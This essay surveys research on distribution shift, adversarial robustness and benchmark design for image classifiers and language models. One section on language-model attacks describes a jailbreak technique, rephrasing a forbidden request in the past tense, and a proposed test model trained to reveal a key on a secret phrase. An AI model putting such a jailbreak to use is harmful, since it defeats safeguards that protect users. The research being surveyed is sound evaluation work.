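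To measure the effect, they labelled 19,000 images from a web collection of about 200 million as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. They used most of these to train programs that sorted the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough that, in a validation sample, 98% of the images assigned to each group belonged there. The programs identified 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the standard test sets, several of which contained at least 5% of images from the wrong group. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images.

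| Training images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing under a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random web sample of the same size. That ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

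The second row makes this a strong result. The random web sample differs from the natural images in many ways, including its large share of ambiguous images, but the second row changes only the 13 million replacements. Sorting errors probably made the measured effect smaller. On a second labelled sample, only 95% of the images sorted as natural were natural, so nearly 3 million of the 57 million may be missorted, and any renditions among them would have helped the model. The experiment covers only one network design and one kind of shift. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result elsewhere, citing work in which training data mattered more than network design, but they didn't test this.

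The same sketches are therefore an OOD test for one model and close to an in-domain test for another. Someone who needs to classify sketches can ignore the difference, because the web-trained model gets about 40% of them right either way. But a researcher who claims that a training method handles unfamiliar data needs to know what the training data contained.

Son and colleagues also question the standard benchmarks for domain generalization. They used a neural network to score how unfamiliar each domain looks compared with the others, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together. As a harder test, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging how unfamiliar its images and its class names were. Performance tended to fall as this distance increased (correlation −0.756).

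The image half of the score had a correlation of only −0.099 on its own, which could easily be chance with 33 datasets, while the class-name half reached −0.608. Much of the datasets' difficulty may therefore come from new classes, which change the task as well as the data, whereas OOD accuracy as defined here keeps the task fixed. Son and colleagues' clustering result is a reason to doubt the old benchmarks, but their new test isn't a neutral replacement, because they designed it alongside their own training method, which did best on the more distant datasets.

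### Attackers who don't follow the rules

Most research on defences gives the attacker a random image and permits only small changes to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers face that limit and couldn't find a convincing one. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
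|---|---|
| A given input with undetectable changes | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

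The person streaming the boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Papers on small changes to inputs often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, and that the cars must cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits under attack. Its threat model let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, but by any amount, the network's accuracy fell to 0% even though the digits stayed readable. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the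 network and succeeded after a median of six tries. The network's adversarial accuracy therefore depended on $\Delta$ and could be anywhere from zero to the best on record.

The simplest attack changes nothing. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, so a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, added a partial dissent. He argued that it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, expected accuracy is

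$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{ID}} + q\,A_{\text{adv}}$$

In the forest example, method B has the higher expected accuracy when $q$ is below one in six, and method A does when $q is above that. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three real models in which one defence beat the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defence was not the best choice at any value of $q$, although neither of the other models dominated it. A method can therefore be on the Pareto front without being the best choice for any user who weighs accuracy this way.

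OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) reported that a defence against one attack often offered no protection against others. In one example, training a model against attacks that limit the change to each colour value at first also helped against attacks that limit the total size of the change, but further training made the model worse against the second kind. The researchers proposed a score named UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which divides a model's average accuracy under a new attack by that of a model trained against that attack, and multiplies by 100. If the two averages were 30% and 60%, the UAR would be 50. The score makes results under different attacks easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the attacks.

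### Test sets that target one model

Some researchers build language benchmarks from examples that a current model gets wrong, which lets them avoid choosing a threat model. Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can do better on such a test just by being different from the current model, without being better overall. Suppose the current model gets 100 of 1,000 candidate questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. A new model also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 20 of those are in the test. The new model scores 80% on the test and the current model scores 0%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000 questions.

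The selection also removes examples that test skills the reference model has already mastered, so a later model could lose those skills without penalty. This objection doesn't apply to attacks that search each model separately for errors. Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest occasional contests in which people compare how hard several systems are to fool.

For routine use, they defend fixed in-domain tests with better data. They want tests that cover the full range of language in a stated domain, have reliable labels, contain enough examples to detect real differences and discourage harmful social biases. The first demand is close to asking for a use, because the designer must name a task, a language variety and a topic. But their goal is scientific, and they don't ask how errors would affect anyone.

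### Simpler targets for language models

Attacks on large language models usually aim to make the model produce output it was trained to refuse. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that current scores combine too many things. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure alongside harmful answers. A model never trained to withhold such text then looks easy to attack, although it would produce the text without an attack. A second language model often judges whether an answer is harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly better than guessing.

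One proposal is to measure each kind of harm separately, starting with narrow ones. A test of whether an attack can make a model use slurs needs no judge, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another proposal is to train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so an attack program that finds none has failed. With an ordinary model, the same result could mean either that the attack is weak or that the defence is strong.

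This is almost the opposite of what Gilmer and colleagues want, since no business depends on guarding that key. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the danger. Rewriting a forbidden request in the past tense got past most leading models of the time, and people found this trick after automatic attacks had missed it. The hidden key is a good way to compare attack programs, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs tests that resemble what its users do. Both papers give reasons to distrust a single score for resistance to attack.

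### A tumour classifier and a content filter

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to regulation in 2023. Drawing on experiments by Corso and colleagues, which it had funded, it concluded that a single technical specification or test for reliability would be a mistake, and that requirements should instead name the kinds of reliability that matter for each use and say how to test them. For example, it considered tampering a greater concern for content moderation than for a classifier that looks for tumours in medical images.

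Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tumour classifiers trained at another hospital. The relevant $Q$ is its own patients and scanners, so it tests both on 2,000 of its own images, 100 of which show tumours. In these invented results, the first classifier finds 90 of the tumours and raises 190 false alarms, while the second finds 70 and raises 38. The second has the higher accuracy, 96.6% against 90%, but it misses 20 more tumours. The hospital should prefer the first if it considers one missed tumour worse than about eight false alarms. Accuracy on blurred photographs or under AutoAttack would be of very little help in this choice.

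A website that blocks prohibited images faces people who crop, mirror and recolour them until a copy gets through. The relevant $\Delta$ includes every change that leaves the image recognisable, so it is much wider than a set of small changes to each pixel. The chance of evasion also depends on the rest of the system. If each altered copy has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, someone with ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. If the site bans an account after the first blocked upload, the same person has a 10% chance per account. The site also has to repeat its tests as evaders change tactics, whereas the hospital can keep its results until its scanners or patients change.

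| | Tumour classifier | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Main test data | Scans from the new hospital | Prohibited images that people have altered to evade detection |
| Weight on attacks | Close to zero | High |
| Costliest error | Probably a missed tumour | Depends on the harm from the image and from blocking lawful ones |
| When to retest | After a change in equipment or patients | Continually |

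Fixed weights on the three measures can't suit both buyers. Separate columns would also fail if the OOD column contained image corruptions and the adversarial column contained small pixel changes, because neither buyer would find the test it needs.

Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, offer a checklist for writing such requirements. It lists 30 qualities that a team can test in a model before installing it, including robustness, resistance and domain adaptability as separate entries. Their survey asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test. Accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and no other property exceeded about 6%. Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy dominates testing in practice, but the sample is small and the question mixed what people do with what they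 think they should do.

### Whether method research needs a default

People who develop training methods can reply that they have no particular use in mind, such as a hospital or website. If each research group chose its own use, it could again pick the test that made its method look best, which shared benchmarks prevent. Bowman and Dahl likewise warn that, without a trusted metric, specialists can choose evaluation settings that hide a lack of progress. Critics of current scores also value common tests. Schwinn and colleagues call for public leaderboards and standard attack settings, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules about small changes made it easier for researchers to build on each other's work.

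The cost of labeling is another argument for sharing test data. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test examples under typical conditions. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Few hospitals could label that many scans to choose between two classifiers, but they could divide the work by building a shared collection.

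These are good reasons to have common tests, but they don't make the results general. A default OOD score measures performance on whichever $Q$ the organisers picked, so it helps other users only if success on that $Q$ carries over to their own data. The record on attacks is discouraging. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the small-change threat model meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would work more widely. But the best solutions came from training directly against the permitted changes, and they didn't seem to work against other threats.

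Default tests can also be built around uses. WILDS already does this with shared datasets for uses such as tumour detection in new hospitals. For attacks, Gilmer and colleagues suggest agreeing on families of changes that preserve an image's content and keeping some families out of training, so that a method can't succeed by preparing for the exact test. The organisers still have to decide which uses and families to include, and users they leave out will get little help. But a column headed "new hospitals" is narrower and clearer than one headed "OOD". A hospital could use it to pick a few promising methods and then test them on its own scans.

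## Whether the three measures carry different information

A shared OOD or adversarial test takes time and money to build, so it is worth building only if in-domain accuracy doesn't already predict the result. If every method scored 20 points lower in the second forest than in the first, the OOD scores would never change anyone's choice of method. Several groups have measured how well one score predicts another across hundreds or thousands of models, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

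### Accuracy on the line

Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and found that classifiers scored lower on them but largely kept their ranking. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern under many other shifts. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-domain accuracy, and the points fell close to a line for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic pose-estimation task. The pattern held across network designs, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times.

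It doesn't hold for every shift. A common measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the other accounts for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark of adversarial accuracy on shifted data, set the values that Miller and colleagues had found for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers beside their own values for adversarially trained ones:

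| Shift | $R^2$, standard training | $R^2$, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected images (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Changed brightness | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pixelation | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Impulse noise | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 |

With standard training, in-domain accuracy predicts accuracy on new images almost perfectly but does not predict accuracy under Gaussian noise at all. Li and colleagues think adversarial training strengthens the link under noise because it limits the damage from corruption, damage that otherwise varies widely between models. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Miller and colleagues first transformed their scores to make the relationship more linear.

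Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation that assumes Gaussian data, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If a shift doubles the spread in every direction, the quantity in brackets halves for every classifier. A classifier at 97.7% (a value of 2) drops to 84.1%, and one at 84.1% (a value of 1) drops to 69.1%. The order stays the same, and on axes that show the bracketed quantity all classifiers lie on one straight line.

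Added noise instead raises the variance by the same amount in every direction, including those in which the original data hardly varied. A classifier that relies on those low-variance directions loses far more accuracy than one that doesn't, even if the two were equally accurate before. This would fit the lack of correlation for Gaussian noise, although real image classifiers aren't linear.

### Effective robustness

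When a line predicts most of a model's OOD accuracy, a researcher who claims that a method handles unfamiliar data well should show that it beats the prediction. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) named the difference effective robustness:

$$\text{ER}(f) = A_{\text{OOD}}(f;Q) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to a group of reference models. Suppose that other classifiers of forest animals follow the invented line $\beta(x) = 1.2x - 45$, with accuracies in percent. The three methods from the forest example then compare as follows:

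| Method | In-domain | OOD | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 69.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 96 | 68 | 70.2 | −2.2 |
| C | 94 | 69 | 67.8 | +1.2 |

Method C has the highest effective robustness, although A is better than C on both accuracies. C beats its prediction by more only because its lower in-domain accuracy lowers that prediction. Effective robustness can therefore show that a method has changed the relationship between the two accuracies, but is a poor guide to which classifier the ecologists should install. Effective robustness also depends on the reference models, since a different group would give a different line.

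### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for Camelyon17, the WILDS task in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. Corso and colleagues saw the same pattern in the public WILDS models, with a linear trend for wildlife and satellite images and much more scatter for Camelyon17.

The widest search for exceptions comes from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine networks that others had already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on new tasks, with different settings and amounts of data, to produce over 31,000 models. From 36 datasets they formed 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and in-domain testing and another with the same classes for OOD testing. The plots of OOD against in-domain accuracy showed four patterns:

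- A rising line, for example from clip art to sketches.
- A vertical line, for example from sketches to photographs, where models with nearly the same in-domain accuracy had very different OOD accuracy.
- A horizontal line near zero, for example from infographics to quick drawings, where every model failed on the new data.
- A shapeless cloud, for example between two locations of automatic wildlife cameras.

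The ecologists could run into the last pattern too, since their task is almost the same. Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation for wildlife photographs, but their test set covers many new cameras, while this pair compares one location with another. Averaging over many cameras may smooth out peculiarities that dominate at a single location.

Wenzel and colleagues argue that the vertical line does not come from a test too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it did, the same networks should come out best on every OOD dataset, but their order was largely random from one dataset pair to the next. Networks that tie in-domain can also differ OOD when errors are averaged over all the tasks. ResNet50 and the Transformer ViT-B both had an average in-domain error of 12.4%, but their average OOD errors were 40.6% and 38.4%, each with a standard error of 0.8 points.

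None of the 172 plots showed OOD accuracy falling as in-domain accuracy rose. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that raising in-domain accuracy is still a good way to raise OOD accuracy, though testing on another unfamiliar dataset was the more reliable way to choose a model. Damien Teney and colleagues (2022) do report cases of an inverse trend in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and argue that earlier studies could miss them because of the models they selected.

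The skin lesion network that relied on surgical ink shows how both findings can be true. Suppose ink identifies the cancerous lesions 95% of the time at the training hospital, and the lesion's appearance does so 85% of the time. Networks that rely more on ink then do better in-domain and worse at a clinic that uses no ink, so networks that differ mainly in their reliance on ink give a falling line. Networks that rely equally on ink but learn from different amounts of data would probably give a rising line. Wenzel and colleagues varied the network, the settings, the image augmentation and the amount of data, but didn't include methods designed to remove shortcuts.

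In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) question the benchmarks themselves. If doctors at the second hospital also draw ink around suspicious lesions, a network that relies on the ink will do well on both tests. Such a benchmark can't show the benefit of ignoring the ink. A strong correlation between accuracy on the two tests may therefore mean that the test data keep the shortcuts that a method was meant to stop the network from using.

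This is a good objection to using such a benchmark to test shortcut removal, but the benchmark can still be useful to someone whose new hospital does use ink. If organisers kept only the datasets on which the linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy fails, they would overstate how often in-domain accuracy misleads. Similarly, the choice of datasets in WILDS leaves open how often accuracy drops.

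### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Research on the relationship between in-domain and adversarial accuracy began with theorists asking whether the two must conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task on which the two conflict.

In one version, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. A strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also 100 weak features, each an independent random number with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 has mean $0.3y$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that predicts its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

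Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Subtracting $0.6y$ from each weak feature moves the mean of their average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

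No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features, an example with a correct strong feature has the same distribution as an unattacked example of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier can't tell them apart, so being right about one means being wrong about the other. The first kind makes up 95% of the attacked data and the second only 5% of the ordinary data, which gives the limit

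$$A_{\text{adv}} \le \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,(1 - A_{\text{ID}}) = 19\,(1 - A_{\text{ID}})$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore scores at most 19% under attack.

The proof depends on an attacker who can make one class look like the other. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that images of different classes in real datasets are too far apart for attacks of the usual size to do this. Suppose images of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and an attack can move an image by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacked image is then within $\varepsilon$ of its original and more than $\varepsilon$ from every image of another class. A rule that assigns each input the class of the nearest unattacked image would therefore classify every image correctly, attacked or not.

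This rule requires every genuine image that could occur, but a training algorithm has only a sample. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) shows that, because training data are limited, adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy even when a single classifier would be best on both ordinary and adversarial images. It also shows that extra unlabelled data can reduce this loss of accuracy. The two replies make a strong case that the conflict isn't built into image recognition, but they don't show that researchers can avoid it with today's data and methods.

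Scores from the public rankings fit this reading. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under their strongest attack. By October 2023, the best model in OODRobustBench reached 93.25% and 70.76%, with the same limit on how much an attack could change each colour value, although the attacks differ. But that model was less accurate on unaltered images than some models with no resistance to attack. The average adversarial accuracy on this RobustBench list was only 53.44% when Bunzel calculated it in 2026.

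### All three scores for the same models

The results of Li and colleagues also allow a direct comparison of the three measures. These five CIFAR-10 models were among the best published by 2023, apart from the last, which ranked 111th under attack:

| Model | In-domain (%) | OOD (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for corrupted images, first | 96.56 | 83.54 | 1.00 |
| Designed for attacks, ranked 2nd | 95.23 | 79.09 | 69.50 |
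| Designed for corrupted images, second | 94.75 | 80.39 | 0.16 |
| Designed for attacks, ranked 1st | 93.25 | 76.04 | 70.76 |
| Designed for attacks, ranked 111th | 83.34 | 64.96 | 43.33 |

In-domain and OOD accuracy rank the models in the same order, except for one swapped neighbouring pair. Two of the top three models fail almost completely under attack, but neither accuracy measure predicts this. Among the models designed to withstand attacks, the first-ranked beats the last-ranked on all three measures, so comparing only those two would suggest that accuracy does predict performance under attack.

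OODRobustBench tests models on images that come from an unfamiliar source and have then been altered by an attacker. Li and colleagues tested 706 models, of which 187 came from RobustBench or other published work. For models trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value, adversarial accuracy averaged 18 points lower on shifted CIFAR-10 images than on familiar ones, and 27 points lower on shifted ImageNet images.

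Adversarial accuracy is much lower on shifted images than on familiar ones, but the drop is mostly predictable. For CIFAR-10, with $x$ as adversarial accuracy on familiar images in percent, the fitted lines are $0.64x - 6.30$ for naturally shifted images and $0.79x - 4.16$ for corrupted ones. For the top-ranked model, at 70.76%, they predict 39.0% and 51.7%, an average of 45.4%. Its measured average was 44.5%, so its effective robustness is about −0.9 points. One well-known method, at 60.98%, fell much further below its predicted average, scoring 35.1% instead of 38.4%, largely because its adversarial accuracy drops sharply on noisy images. It lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, against an average loss of 9.

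In-domain accuracy does not reliably predict adversarial accuracy on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two, or between in-domain adversarial accuracy and OOD accuracy. On ImageNet, they found only a weak correlation. These results are compatible with the finding in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (Zou and Liu, 2023) that existing methods for OOD generalization are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

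Li and colleagues also extend their lines to a hypothetical model with perfect adversarial accuracy on familiar images. It would score 57.7% on naturally shifted images and 74.8% on corrupted ones, an average of 66%, which they treat as an upper limit for existing methods. This estimate holds only if the lines stay straight well past the best model so far. If they were fitted to scores transformed by the inverse of $\Phi$, as in the Gaussian example, any rising line would predict perfect accuracy on shifted images for a model with perfect accuracy on familiar ones. The lines are useful for predicting the performance of models close to existing ones, but the 66% figure results mainly from the choice of axes.

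Adversarial accuracy under one threat model also may not predict accuracy under another. For the CIFAR-10 models trained with a limit on the change to each colour value, accuracy under that limit predicted accuracy under a larger one almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$). It predicted accuracy under a limit on the total change fairly well (0.74), but hardly predicted accuracy under an attack that bends the image slightly (0.10) or one that searches for changes within a limit on perceptual difference (0.02). One method ranked 70th under the familiar attack but 3rd when methods were ranked on the new attacks and shifted images instead.

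### What moves when the training changes

Hesse and colleagues made the most useful comparison for someone choosing a training method, because they matched models that differ mainly in how researchers had trained them. Multiplying their relative robustness scores by ordinary accuracy gives these approximate accuracies:

| Change in training | Matched models | In-domain (%) | OOD (%) | Attacked (%) |
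|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 82 → 74 | 49 → 47 | 10 → 38 |
| Larger labelled dataset, for Transformers | 16 | 81 → 84 | 49 → 58 | 17 → 14 |
| Pre-training without labels, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 81 → 84 | 47 → 61 | 13 → 20 |
| Joint training on images and text | 24 | 81 → 74 | 45 → 74 | 15 → 7 |

Every pair of measures moves in the same direction in some rows and in opposite directions in others. A researcher therefore can't infer from the in-domain score how the other two changed. Adversarial training and joint training on images and text each lowered in-domain accuracy by about 8 points, but adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 28 points, while joint training raised OOD accuracy by 29.

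Some of the smaller changes may be chance. The two falls in attacked accuracy are significant only at a loose threshold ($p < 0.2$) in the relative scores, and the effect of adversarial training on OOD robustness isn't significant at any threshold tested. The models in the last row classify ImageNet photographs without further training on them, so the photographs are less in-domain for them than for the other models. The web data that such models learn from also often contain the kinds of drawings used as OOD images. Data can't fully explain their OOD accuracy, though, because the best of them reached 87%, against 79% for the best of the other models that learned from similarly large datasets.

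Corso and colleagues found some methods that improve most measures at once. Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model raised their combined reliability score by about 0.08 on average over three tasks, and combining several models raised it by about 0.12. They compared the best model of each group with the best standard model, which favours groups with more models because they have more chances at a high score. On the wildlife task, adversarial training improved adversarial robustness but always reduced in-domain accuracy and robustness to distribution shift.

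### Why the studies disagree

These results seem hard to reconcile with some researchers' summaries. Corso and colleagues call their measures largely independent, Li and colleagues find nearly perfect linear relationships, and Hesse and colleagues report that accuracy and adversarial robustness rise together across 326 models. Much of the difference arises because the groups correlated different things.

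The correlation between adversarial and OOD robustness depends most on which models are compared. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 in a small pool of models similar to one used in earlier work, but no significant correlation in their full pool. The correlation was negative among convolutional networks, the older family that includes ResNet, and positive among Transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the smaller version of ImageNet. Each result accurately describes the models tested but can't be assumed to hold for others.

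Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line from in-domain to OOD accuracy for each pair of datasets and tested whether any other measure could explain the remaining differences in OOD accuracy. Adversarial accuracy added little or nothing. This may be because their 31,000 models vary in network, data, augmentation and settings, but none was adversarially trained. Without adversarial training, a model's accuracy under attack may mostly reflect its in-domain accuracy. Adding models like those in the OODRobustBench table, which range from under 1% to over 70% accuracy under attack at similar in-domain accuracy, would weaken that link.

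The width of the accuracy range also changes the result. Suppose OOD accuracy equals in-domain accuracy minus 20 points, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If in-domain accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points across the pool, then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 2^2}$$

This is 0.96 for a pool that mixes weak and strong models ($\sigma = 10$), 0.20 for a group of strong rivals ($\sigma = 1$), and 0.002 for models that differ only in their random seed ($\sigma = 0.1$). The relationship is the same in all three cases, and only $\sigma$ differs. This difference accounts for much of the apparent conflict between Miller and colleagues, who compared models of many kinds, and D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 ResNet models had nearly equal in-domain accuracy.

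Li and colleagues saw this effect. Under shifts such as noise, fog and contrast, where the line already fitted poorly, the fit got even worse when they removed the weaker models. Researchers comparing new methods usually work with the strongest models, for which in-domain accuracy is least informative.

Some studies correlate raw accuracies, but Corso and colleagues use ratios to in-domain accuracy. They also sort the models into seven groups by method and subtract each group's average before computing $R^2$:

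| Pair of measures | Wildlife photographs | Satellite images | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy and OOD robustness | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| In-domain accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| OOD robustness and adversarial robustness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These values are very low, but the first row doesn't contradict accuracy on the line. If every model's OOD accuracy were 70% of its in-domain accuracy, in-domain accuracy would predict OOD accuracy perfectly, but the ratio would be 0.70 for every model and would correlate with nothing. Subtracting the group averages also removes the differences between methods, which someone choosing a method wants to know. The table mainly shows that, within one family of methods, a model with higher in-domain accuracy doesn't reliably keep a larger or smaller share of it on other data.

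Using ratios can also change the conclusion drawn from a result. Li and colleagues observe that the models with the highest adversarial accuracy lose the most when either the data or the attack changes. On average across the tests on shifted images and the tests with new attacks, their top model falls by 31 points, from 70.8% to 40.1%, and the model ranked 111th falls by 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.1%. But the two models keep almost the same share of their starting scores, 57% and 58% respectively.

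A weak attack can create differences that aren't real. In Hesse and colleagues' study, a set of longer training recipes appeared to raise adversarial robustness from 0.12 to as much as 0.47 without any adversarial training, while OOD robustness fell from 0.52 to 0.31. This apparent trade-off depends on adversarial scores from two simple gradient attacks. Under AutoAttack, the same models scored 0.05, against 0.03 for ordinary training. The simple attacks probably missed input changes that a better search found easily.

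Under AutoAttack, the 326 models had an average adversarial robustness of only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The positive correlation between robustness and accuracy remained, but nearly all the models failed. The more accurate ones failed somewhat less, but that doesn't mean that training for accuracy produces resistance to attack.

A correlation between two measures across existing models also does not show that a new method will improve both. Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate models in their full pool tended to be more robust to attack, but when researchers applied adversarial training to particular networks, robustness rose and accuracy fell. Many features of models in the pool, such as larger size, improve both scores, and a new method may have none of them.

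### One general factor

Some researchers claim more broadly that most benchmark scores reflect a single underlying quality. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) combined language models' results on general ability tests into one score and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt (2025) gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's own data before testing it. The rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely, and one factor accounted for most of the variation in the scores.

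The second result is only limited evidence about OOD performance, because training on a benchmark's own data turns its test set into an in-domain test. The agreement therefore suggests that a model which adapts well to one task usually adapts well to others, but someone with no training data from the second forest can't adapt a model in this way.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated scores. They kept four such factors. One covered accuracy on in-domain, corrupted and attacked images, and also contributed strongly to OOD accuracy. A second contributed to almost every score on unfamiliar data and to no other scores. The other two concerned calibration and differences between groups of examples. Among these models, OOD accuracy adds information that the other measures don't,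 and adversarial accuracy adds very little, though the finding about adversarial accuracy comes from models without adversarial training.

Even a dominant general factor can leave differences that matter to a user. Suppose OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a pool of models, and a general factor accounts for 90% of its variance. The remaining standard deviation is $10\sqrt{0.1}$, or 3.2 points. Two methods that tie on the general factor would typically differ by 4 or 5 points in OOD accuracy. That is more than the 1.5 points that separated standard training from most of its alternatives in Gokhale and colleagues' language results.

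## Whether optimising one measure has overstated progress

Because the three measures only partly predict one another, a method can gain several points on the one its designers tuned for and none on the others. Critics often conclude that benchmark scores overstate progress, but they make three different claims. Suppose a team modifies method A from the forest example and reports that accuracy in the second forest rises from 70% to 75%. Critics could object in these ways:

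- The gain wasn't real. When another team tunes both versions equally carefully, they tie.
- The gain was real but didn't carry over. The new version does score 75% in the second forest, but it does no better than the old one in a third forest or under attack.
- The gain came at another measure's expense. The new version scores 75% in the second forest, but its in-domain accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

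Reporting more measures would reveal the lost in-domain accuracy and the lack of improvement elsewhere, but it wouldn't expose a false gain, because a badly run comparison gives wrong results on any measure.

### Domain generalization under equal conditions

By 2020 researchers were publishing many new methods each year for domain generalization, where the test domains are absent from training. They tested these methods with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test named DomainBed and used it to compare standard training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

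Their standard training beat the best published OOD average on all four datasets for which they made this comparison:

| Dataset | Best published method (%) | Standard training in DomainBed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (digits at different angles) | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65.5 | 67.5 |

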